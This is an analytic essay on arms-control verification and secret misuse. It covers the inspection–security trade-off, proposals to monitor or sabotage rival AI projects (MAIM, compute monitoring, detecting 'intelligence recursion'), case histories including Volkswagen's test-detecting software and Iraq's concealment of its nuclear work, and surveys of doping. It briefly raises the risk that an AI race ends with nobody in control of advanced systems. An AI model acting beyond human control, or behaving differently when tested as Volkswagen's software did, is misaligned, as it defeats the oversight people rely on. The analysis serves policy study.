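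After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war. The United States was also supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American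 officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This is unusually good evidence of motive because of the recordings. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is less certain, because they assume Washington wanted to remove Saddam mainly over the weapons. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so a deal would have needed lasting inspections.

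Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's naval staff expected to hear of any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men who looked like civilians. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 and both Britain and France thought the supervision effective. But Britain would not accept inspection at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and a minister warned that inspectors would expose "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against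 Germany.

Cold War cases allow closer comparison because the rivals stayed the same while the outcome changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers. In the early 1970s they agreed to limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without inspectors.

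Satellites could not reliably track intermediate-range missiles, which were small and moved around on launchers, so in talks from 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. In talks from 1985 to 1987 the United States proposed intrusive inspection of a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of other missiles. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, understanding that some violations could go undetected.

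Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership came to regard its generals' objections to inspection as a cover for waste and incompetence. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, including a new leader, can itself make arms control possible. Rivals who had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The INF Treaty fits this explanation as well as it fits the trade-off, and one case is not enough to tell which is right.

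Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure does not measure how often the trade-off, rather than ambition or distrust, prevented a deal.

### Comparing 24 weapons technologies

A study of a few chosen cases may leave out those that do not fit. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to avoid this by covering every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform. They counted 24 technologies and split some that had changed greatly over time, which gave 29 episodes.

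They rated each episode high or low on two properties. For distinguishability, they asked whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, are developed separately and are deployed in visibly different ways, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship scores high because its guns and armour set it apart from a merchant ship, while nuclear technology scores low because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

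The other property is integration, or how widely a technology is used across military and civilian life. Vaynman and Volpe rated it separately for the military and the civilian economy, based on the range of a technology's uses and how cheaply people could adopt it. A deal needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection can do more harm when integration is high, because inspectors see much more than the weapon the deal limits. The ratings for distinguishability and integration together sort technologies into four groups.

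| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology. The superpowers reached agreements on both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States often agreed, relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached agreements in three, and accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. States reached one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has severe verification problems. |

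Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". The contrast with nuclear technology shows why both properties matter. Inspectors at a civilian reactor learn much about a country's ability to build a bomb but very little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 discussions with the United States, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use such inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military danger.

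Technologies that moved from one group to another provide the most persuasive evidence. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. During the 1970s both superpowers developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with others, which could equally be used to repair a satellite or disable one. Armed forces and businesses also began to depend on satellites for many more purposes. The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it did not belong there.

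Even so, the data are limited. One agreement in five cases is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. That range assumes the five cases are independent, but the same two superpowers dominate several of the negotiations. The high and low ratings also hide differences of degree. The researchers who assigned them had proposed the theory and knew how the negotiations had ended, although they published their coding rules so that others could check them.

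SALT I shows how much depends on interpretation. Coe and Vaynman attribute its success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that Soviet military missiles had become visibly different from space rockets, and that satellites had little to do with this change. Both explanations are plausible, and Vaynman co-wrote both. The data set can show that agreements have been rare where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and archives can show that negotiators worried about inspection for that reason. But the data set cannot show how much the technology contributed to the failures, or that agreements on a new technology with the same ratings must also fail.

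### What the comparison implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and conclude that attempts to limit military AI will face insurmountable problems. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a state that lets inspectors read the code may reveal the workings of many of its other systems. They suggest that states should instead agree on behaviour whose effects others can observe, such as not attacking certain targets. But nobody can respond until the damage is done, which is a serious weakness if the first violation is decisive.

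The data support this forecast only indirectly, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only form part of weapons or improve them, such as microprocessors and electricity. They describe AI as largely an enabling technology of this kind, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory to a type of technology they did not test.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applied the two properties to foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks. He agreed that integration is high and distinguishability generally low, but found that distinguishability varies with the stage of development. A trained model that helps doctors make diagnoses could also help battlefield medics, and a customer service chatbot could be adapted for intelligence analysis. He considered computing power the most promising thing to monitor, although a data centre that runs climate models could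 also run military simulations. Agreements might therefore work better if they covered computing hardware, provided engineers can design checks on chips that reveal little other information, or if they restricted particular weapons that use AI.

States may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the two sides may hold different beliefs about W, the value of successful cheating. If the monitor thinks W is 15 and the rival thinks it is 6, the monitor will demand far more inspection than the rival considers reasonable. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless favour cooperation on safety, partly because they think a race could end with nobody in control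 of the most advanced systems.

### What follows detection

In 1961, Fred Iklé asked what happens after a violation is detected, a question that even perfect inspection doesn't answer. Roberts recounts that Iklé had little faith in a response that only restored the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. The violator would gain if undetected and lose nothing if caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier deterrence formula, p ≥ G/(G + L), L would then be zero, so detection would have to be certain to deter a violation.

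In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that cheats loses its share of the surplus, S, when the deal ends, so ending the deal is itself a penalty if S is large. If S is small, the injured side has to do more than end the deal to punish the cheat, and Iklé warned that this means both paying for larger forces and accepting a more dangerous arms race. Other countries may not help. Roberts noted in 2001 that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Many American allies had also stopped trusting Washington's evidence after it accused the Soviet Union of using toxic weapons in the 1980s and failed to convince them.

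A recent proposal for AI would have states act before a rival gains a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states will not stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance, creating a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could still retaliate after an attack. MAIM instead relies on disabling the project before it succeeds, through means that would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

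The threat of sabotage meets part of Iklé's challenge, because the state that responds does not have to defeat a rival that already has a decisive advantage or persuade allies with public evidence. But the threat may be too weak. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Iklé made the same complaint about restorative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that states could aim their threats at the most dangerous methods, above all "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A state that avoided recursion could keep the rest of its AI programme, so it would lose less by complying than by being sabotaged. This is a good answer if rivals can tell recursion from ordinary research.

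Governments may not detect a rival's bid for superintelligence in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but that progress may come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than American ones. False alarms are also dangerous. A government that sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service might conclude that China is pursuing superintelligence, and attack. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and spies sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise argues that the MAIM proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

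Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think that inspection agreements, open communication and a known ladder of responses would reduce the danger. They argue that red lines need not be exact, since the United States deters attacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would trigger retaliation. They also argue that rivals would have time to act, because most projections have a recursion taking months to years rather than the days or weeks that some have suggested.

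The first part of this reply does not meet the objection, because even if being unable to see a rival's progress is just as dangerous without MAIM, a threat of sabotage still fails if nobody sees when to carry it out. The argument about timing is stronger, though it rests on projections. A rival that needed six months to notice and confirm a recursion could still intervene if the recursion took two years, but would be far too late if it took six weeks. The start of a recursion may also be hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish recursion from research in which AI merely assists people, but Rendall and colleagues think that the early stages of a self-reinforcing loop may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. An outside observer would have to judge how much the remaining humans were contributing, and arms control has had trouble with distinctions of this kind.

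MAIM sharpens the trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out because what they learned could have helped his enemies to attack. MAIM would require states to leave their most valuable AI projects both visible to rivals and open to attack by them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept this because protecting a project thoroughly would be slow and expensive, and because rivals would treat it as a sign of aggression. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, also favors deterrence over racing but predicts that deterrence would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. The paper warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

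## Case histories of secret programmes and hidden devices

In the models, detection probability is a single number. Case histories show what determines it, because after a secret is exposed, investigators can compare what the inspectors checked with what the misuser was doing at the time. Five well-documented secrets lasted between about eight and fifty years: a Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, software that let Volkswagen's diesel cars cheat emissions tests, a Swiss encryption company secretly owned by foreign intelligence services, and a Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty.

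### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, so the Soviet military stood to gain an arsenal that its main rival no longer had.

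Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a commercial organisation. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, one of its senior officials, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and help from the health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB.

The Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries little chance of discovering the Soviet weapons programme. It provides for no inspections, and equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, to pursue a debunked conspiracy theory about Ukraine. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but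 the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe it.

Defectors revealed the secret. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand staff. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. Chas (2022) credits the two men with revealing that the Soviet military had mass-produced smallpox as a weapon.

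The Soviet biological weapons programme did not end quickly after it was exposed. When Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the programme, helped to write the Soviet denial. Alibekov, a Biopreparat official, took it to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. Some of the work continued under the Russian Federation into the 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

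### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had promised to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that such material stays in peaceful use. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes how the agency visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check the reactors, fuel laboratory and store that Iraq had declared. These facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha and partly at places the inspectors never saw.

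The IAEA had the right to demand special inspections outside declared sites. But Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, a former inspector's account, argues that the agency has used this right so rarely that it has in practice given it up. Regular inspections also failed to prevent all misuse of declared buildings. IAEA records from 1991 describe undeclared plutonium production by Iraq in facilities the agency was inspecting, though the total was only about six grams, far too little for a weapon.

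American intelligence knew more about Iraq's nuclear programme than the inspectors did. The United States knew, for instance, that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate, and bombed it on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in the country.

Access alone was not enough to expose Iraq's programme. In May 1991 the first inspection team found wrecked buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment, and debris that they had brought from elsewhere to hide what had gone on there. Iraq said that Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but the team noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes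 by a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Veterans of the American wartime calutron project helped interpret the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept it out for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. When intelligence located the magnets again, the inspectors arrived without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq had kept the programme secret for most of a decade, but within days it admitted working on three methods of enrichment and possessing almost 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

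The IAEA then began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole and to ask whether its declaration was complete, instead of checking each declared facility separately. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, supports this work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that countries that accept the protocol must provide information on every building at a nuclear site and let inspectors in at short notice. Inspectors can also visit other places to resolve inconsistencies.

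Such assurance takes a long time and needs the country's help. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), noted that the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries remained in peaceful use, and was still evaluating another 63 countries that had the protocol in force. Iran's lack of cooperation had left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

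### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's engineers, like Iraq's officials, knew what the inspectors would examine. In 2006 the company was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where tighter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admits that supervisors realised they could not design a car that met the limits and attracted enough customers. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a pattern of speeds they had published. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

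Several Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in the autumn of 2006. A supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught. In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads. They improved the software's ability to recognise a test by making it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which does not happen when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen then installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and presented it as an improvement.

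Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light because West Virginia University researchers, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars on the road rather than in a laboratory. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen learned of them in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for 17 months. The regulators ran further tests, asked more specific questions, and threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted the deception two weeks later.

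The advantage was valuable but not decisive, and the authorities could take back far more than the company had gained. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* counts about 590,000 American vehicles. With a separate $15 billion civil settlement, the cost came to more than $32,000 per car. If Volkswagen had earned $3,000 from each car, the formula p ≥ G/(G + L) implies that a detection probability of about 8% should have been enough to deter it. Either the supervisors thought detection was less likely than that, or they cared more about delivering the engine than about a loss that would fall mainly on shareholders. Volkswagen could also survive the penalty. The Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) noted that it would have bankrupted many companies, but Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash.

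Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor for up to three years. In 2017 the European Union began to require road tests for new car models, which makes it harder for software to detect an emissions test.

### Crypto AG

Checking the encryption machines that governments bought from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, was much harder than repeating a road test, which takes only a car and the right instruments. A weakened machine still scrambles and unscrambles messages correctly, so the customer sees nothing wrong. Finding the weakness takes expert analysis of the encryption method, and many customers had chosen a specialist supplier because they lacked that expertise.

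According to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought into Crypto in 1971 through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company sold secure machines to a few countries, including Switzerland, and sold other countries machines whose messages the two services could read. The services read hundreds of thousands of messages between governments, embassies and military commands, and allegedly targeted more than 100 countries until at least 2018. Whether this counts as misuse depends on whose rules apply. The owners' governments had approved the operation, but the customers had bought the machines to keep their messages secret, and the exports came from a country that presented itself as neutral.

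Outsiders had suspected Crypto for years. Iran detained one of its representatives in 1992, and DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release. The arrest helped persuade the BND to leave the operation a year later, but the CIA stayed.

Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 that foreign services were behind the encryption company Crypto AG. According to a parliamentary inquiry reported by The Local (2020), Swiss intelligence did not expose them and later benefited from sharing information. It therefore had an interest in keeping quiet. The government ministers in office in 2019 did not find out until that autumn. Swissinfo adds that people in the defence ministry had destroyed files between 2011 and 2014.

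In February 2020, journalists used 280 pages of leaked documents to reveal that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, almost fifty years earlier. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry made twelve recommendations to the government, but these could not undo the advantage the agencies had gained by reading messages encrypted on the company's rigged machines.

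### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and each side then relied on its own intelligence to monitor the other. The United States assesses that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

Russia hid the 9M729 missile by exploiting a kind of test that the INF Treaty permitted. The treaty let a country fire a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a 2018 statement to reporters, Coats said that Russia first fired the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher, then fired it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful unless an observer knew that both involved the same missile.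 Russia was also testing similar, permitted missiles at the same site.

American intelligence did make the connection, early enough to allow a response. The United States confronted Russia in 2013, but Russia completed its flight tests in 2015 and had deployed several battalions of the missile by late 2018. Russia denied any violation, accused the United States of breaking the treaty, and asked for more details. Coats believed Russia wanted those details to find out how the United States had detected the missile.

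American officials had to choose between publishing the evidence, which could help Russia hide its next project, and withholding it, which left other countries to take Washington's word. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until an American official named it in late 2017, and then said that its range was legal. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) describes how little the public knew until Coats spoke.

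The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build similar missiles. Iklé had thought this kind of restorative response too weak to deter a violator. Regulators could stop Volkswagen from selling its next cars, but the United States could not withhold anything that Russia needed badly enough to give up the missile.

### South Africa's nuclear disarmament

South Africa is the best example of inspectors providing lasting assurance. It built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Building them did not violate the treaty because South Africa was not yet a member, but it did not tell the IAEA about them when it joined. In an interview for PNNL, a US national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled that South Africa had melted the bomb material into ingots and presented them as part of its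 initial stock.

Before South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons programme, inspectors' accounting suggested that some uranium was missing. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and an enrichment plant concentrates this isotope without changing the total amount. A plant that takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium receives about 710 kg of uranium-235. If its products and waste together contain 650 kg, either 60 kg is somewhere else or the records are wrong. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that the IAEA's first report, in September 1992, found "apparent discrepancies" of this sort at two plants but did not mention a weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. Once inspectors could account for the uranium that had gone into the weapons, the pilot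 plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium agreed with South Africa's declaration.

South Africa then let inspectors visit any place connected with the programme and granted every request to see others. It excluded only questions about foreign suppliers and military delivery systems. Kelley spent about 30 days in the field investigating the weapons themselves, while checking the uranium accounts took hundreds of person-days. He found the declarations true as far as anyone could determine, although South Africa had destroyed most of its records. The IAEA formally concluded only in 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

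South Africa's government had already given up its nuclear weapons and wanted others to believe it, so it offered inspectors access that no agreement required. The IAEA has since said it needs cooperation beyond even the Additional Protocol to check whether a country with a substantial nuclear past has declared everything. The inspectors could also add up a physical quantity, which would have been much harder with germs or software. South Africa had also ended chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that only the nuclear programme was internationally verified.

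Other governments must also be willing to accept what inspectors find. By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively, and in Kelley's account the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. South Africa had been open before anyone threatened it, and foreign governments trusted it enough to let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection.

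### How the secrets came out

The table compares the five secrets. Each duration runs from the start of the misuse, or the signing of the ban, to when outsiders could establish what was happening.

| Secret | Formal check at the time | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet biological weapons** | None | 17 years (1972–1989) | A defector |
| **Iraq's nuclear programme** | Visits twice a year to declared buildings | Most of a decade, until 1991 | Access after defeat in war, guided by intelligence |
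| **Volkswagen's software** | Laboratory tests with a published pattern of speeds | 9 years (2006–2015) | Independent road tests, then an employee |
| **Crypto AG** | Customers' own checks and Swiss oversight | 49 years (1971–2020) | Leaked documents |
| **Russia's 9M729 missile** | No inspections after 2001 | About 8 years (mid-2000s to 2013) | American intelligence |

Routine inspection exposed none of the five, but this is weaker evidence against inspection than it seems. Nobody was inspecting Soviet laboratories or, by then, Russian missiles. Only Iraq and Volkswagen faced regular official checks, and both knew how often the checks would come and could predict exactly what they would cover. Models of announced inspection assume that a misuser knows how often inspectors will come but not where they will look. The unannounced visit to the Iraqi camp and the road tests in the United States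 succeeded because Iraq and Volkswagen had not prepared for them.

The Arms Control Association's *Don't Just Trust, Verify* credits the IAEA's first inspection in North Korea, in 1992, with revealing the country's nuclear programme. It also criticises the agency for missing secret programmes in Iran and Libya.

Each route to exposure produced a different kind of evidence. Pasechnik could describe the purpose and scale of the Soviet programme, which satellites could not, but governments had to judge whether he was telling the truth. Intelligence revealed the Russian missile relatively early but was difficult to publish. The leaked Crypto documents gave a detailed account, but decades too late to help the company's customers. The road tests were cheap and easy to repeat, but Volkswagen could dispute what the results meant until regulators threatened its sales. In Iraq, inspectors used intelligence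 to decide where to go and brought back photographs that Iraq could not explain away.

Large numbers of insiders did not guarantee early exposure. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If 1,000 people knew enough to expose it for the whole period, 17,000 person-years passed before the first of them defected. The Soviet Union guarded its borders and punished disclosure severely, so the rate of exposure per person-year may be much higher elsewhere. But Volkswagen's engineers lived in a democracy and had objected in 2006, and nine years passed before one of their colleagues told a regulator.

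### The cases that history leaves out

Undetected misuse leaves no record, so we cannot use these histories to estimate how often misuse succeeds. They also understate how long secrets last. If 100 secret programmes begin in the same year and each has a 5% chance of exposure every year, about 64 will have been exposed after 20 years. A historian who averages those 64 will conclude that a secret lasts about 9 years, when the true average is 20, because the calculation leaves out the 36 programmes that have lasted longest.

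Some successful detections are also missing from the public record. Kelley explains that the IAEA often prefers an informal "transparency visit" to a formal special inspection, because both sides can then settle a question in private, even when the agency can establish that a country broke its agreement. Because violations that inspectors find early and resolve quietly may never become public, published cases can overrepresent the ones they missed for years and make inspection look worse than it is.

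People who decide not to misuse a technology leave even less evidence. Imagine that 100 companies consider cheating and an inspection system deters 90 of them. Of the ten that cheat, inspectors catch two and journalists expose three. The public sees five scandals, three of which the inspectors missed, but cannot see the 90 companies that complied. Inspectors cannot easily prove compliance either. Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes John Carlson, a former chair of the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, on why a conclusion that nothing is hidden can never be as firm as a count of declared material.

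Iraq is one of the few cases where we can see a government holding back. *UN Inspections in Iraq*, a progress report from the time, records that shortly before the 2003 invasion the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, called verification an important deterrent to Iraq's resuming its weapons work. Iraq had already suspended its programmes but planned to restart them once sanctions ended, so something was restraining it. Inspections were probably only part of the reason, because Iraq also did not rebuild its nuclear programme between December 1998 and November 2002, when inspectors were absent but sanctions and the threat of attack remained.

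## Surveys and estimates of misuse that was never caught

Case histories leave out misuse that nobody discovered, but researchers can still estimate how common it is. They can ask people about their own behaviour in a way that protects those who confess, a method used mainly to study doping in sport. They can also look for an event that suddenly exposed cases that would normally have stayed hidden, and one of the best-known uses of this method concerns fraud by large companies.

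### A question that protects the person answering

Few people admit cheating when asked directly. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that randomly assigned German athletes to different kinds of question. Only 0.2% admitted doping when asked outright, although about 0.8% of German athletes were failing official tests. A question designed to hide individual answers gave an estimate of 6.8%.

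Stanley Warner proposed this design, called randomized response, in 1965. In the version that doping researchers use most often, each athlete silently thinks of a person whose birthday they know. If the birthday falls in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answers a harmless question about whether it is in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete says whether they have doped in the past year. In a survey of 900 athletes, about 300 would get the harmless question and about 600 the doping question. The researcher sees only "yes" or "no" and never learns which question an athlete answered.

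Suppose 330 athletes say yes. About 300 answered the harmless question, and half of them, 150, should have said yes. The other 180 yes answers must have come from the 600 athletes who got the doping question, so the doping rate is 180/600, or 30%. In general, if λ is the share of athletes who say yes and p is the chance of getting the doping question, the rate is

π = [λ − (1 − p)/2]/p.

A yes does not prove that an athlete doped, since 105 of the 330 yes answers in this example come from clean athletes who got the harmless question. Anyone accused can say they were answering the question about their birthday. The protection is incomplete, however, because a yes raises the chance that a particular athlete doped from 30% to 68%. The extra randomness also makes the estimate less precise, so the researcher needs about 2.5 times as many people as a direct survey would need if everyone answered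 it honestly.

### Doping at two championships in 2011

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used this method at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*). About 93% of the athletes they approached took part, 1,203 in Daegu and 965 in Doha. An estimated 43.6% of athletes in Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 47.9%) and 57.1% in Doha (52.4 to 61.8%) had knowingly doped in the past year. Official testers at the same events found 2 positives among 440 athletes in Daegu and 24 among 670 in Doha.

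Some athletes may have answered without reading. They had to press "yes" twice to reach the survey, and those who answered fastest also said yes most often. When Ulrich and colleagues removed at least the fastest 30%, the estimates fell to 30–31% in Daegu and 45–49% in Doha, which they treat as lower bounds. Dopers who lied would have made the estimates too low. As a check, the researchers also used the method in Doha to ask about vitamins and other permitted supplements. The estimate was 70%, which matched earlier studies of elite athletes.

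The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) paid for the survey, but the results took nearly six years to appear while WADA, the international athletics federation and the researchers negotiated over who could publish them.

The same project tried a second method, the single sample count. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one saying that they had doped, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average would have been 2 if nobody had doped, and doping could only raise it. The averages were about 1.8 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, which would imply a negative number of dopers, so many athletes must have reported too low a number.

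The estimated doping rate depends on why some athletes gave numbers that were too low. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number at random, which gave rates of 21.2% in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha. A model with no doping at all fitted the Doha data better, but they rejected it as unlikely. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that athletes left out some true statements, either deliberately or because they lost count. Under that assumption, the same data gave rates of at least 36.7% in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. Overall, the two models fitted about equally well.

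| | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive tests** | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| **Randomized response, all answers** | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| **Randomized response, fastest answers removed** | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| **Single sample count, Petróczi and colleagues** | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| **Single sample count, Ulrich and colleagues** | At least 36.7% | At least 39.9% |

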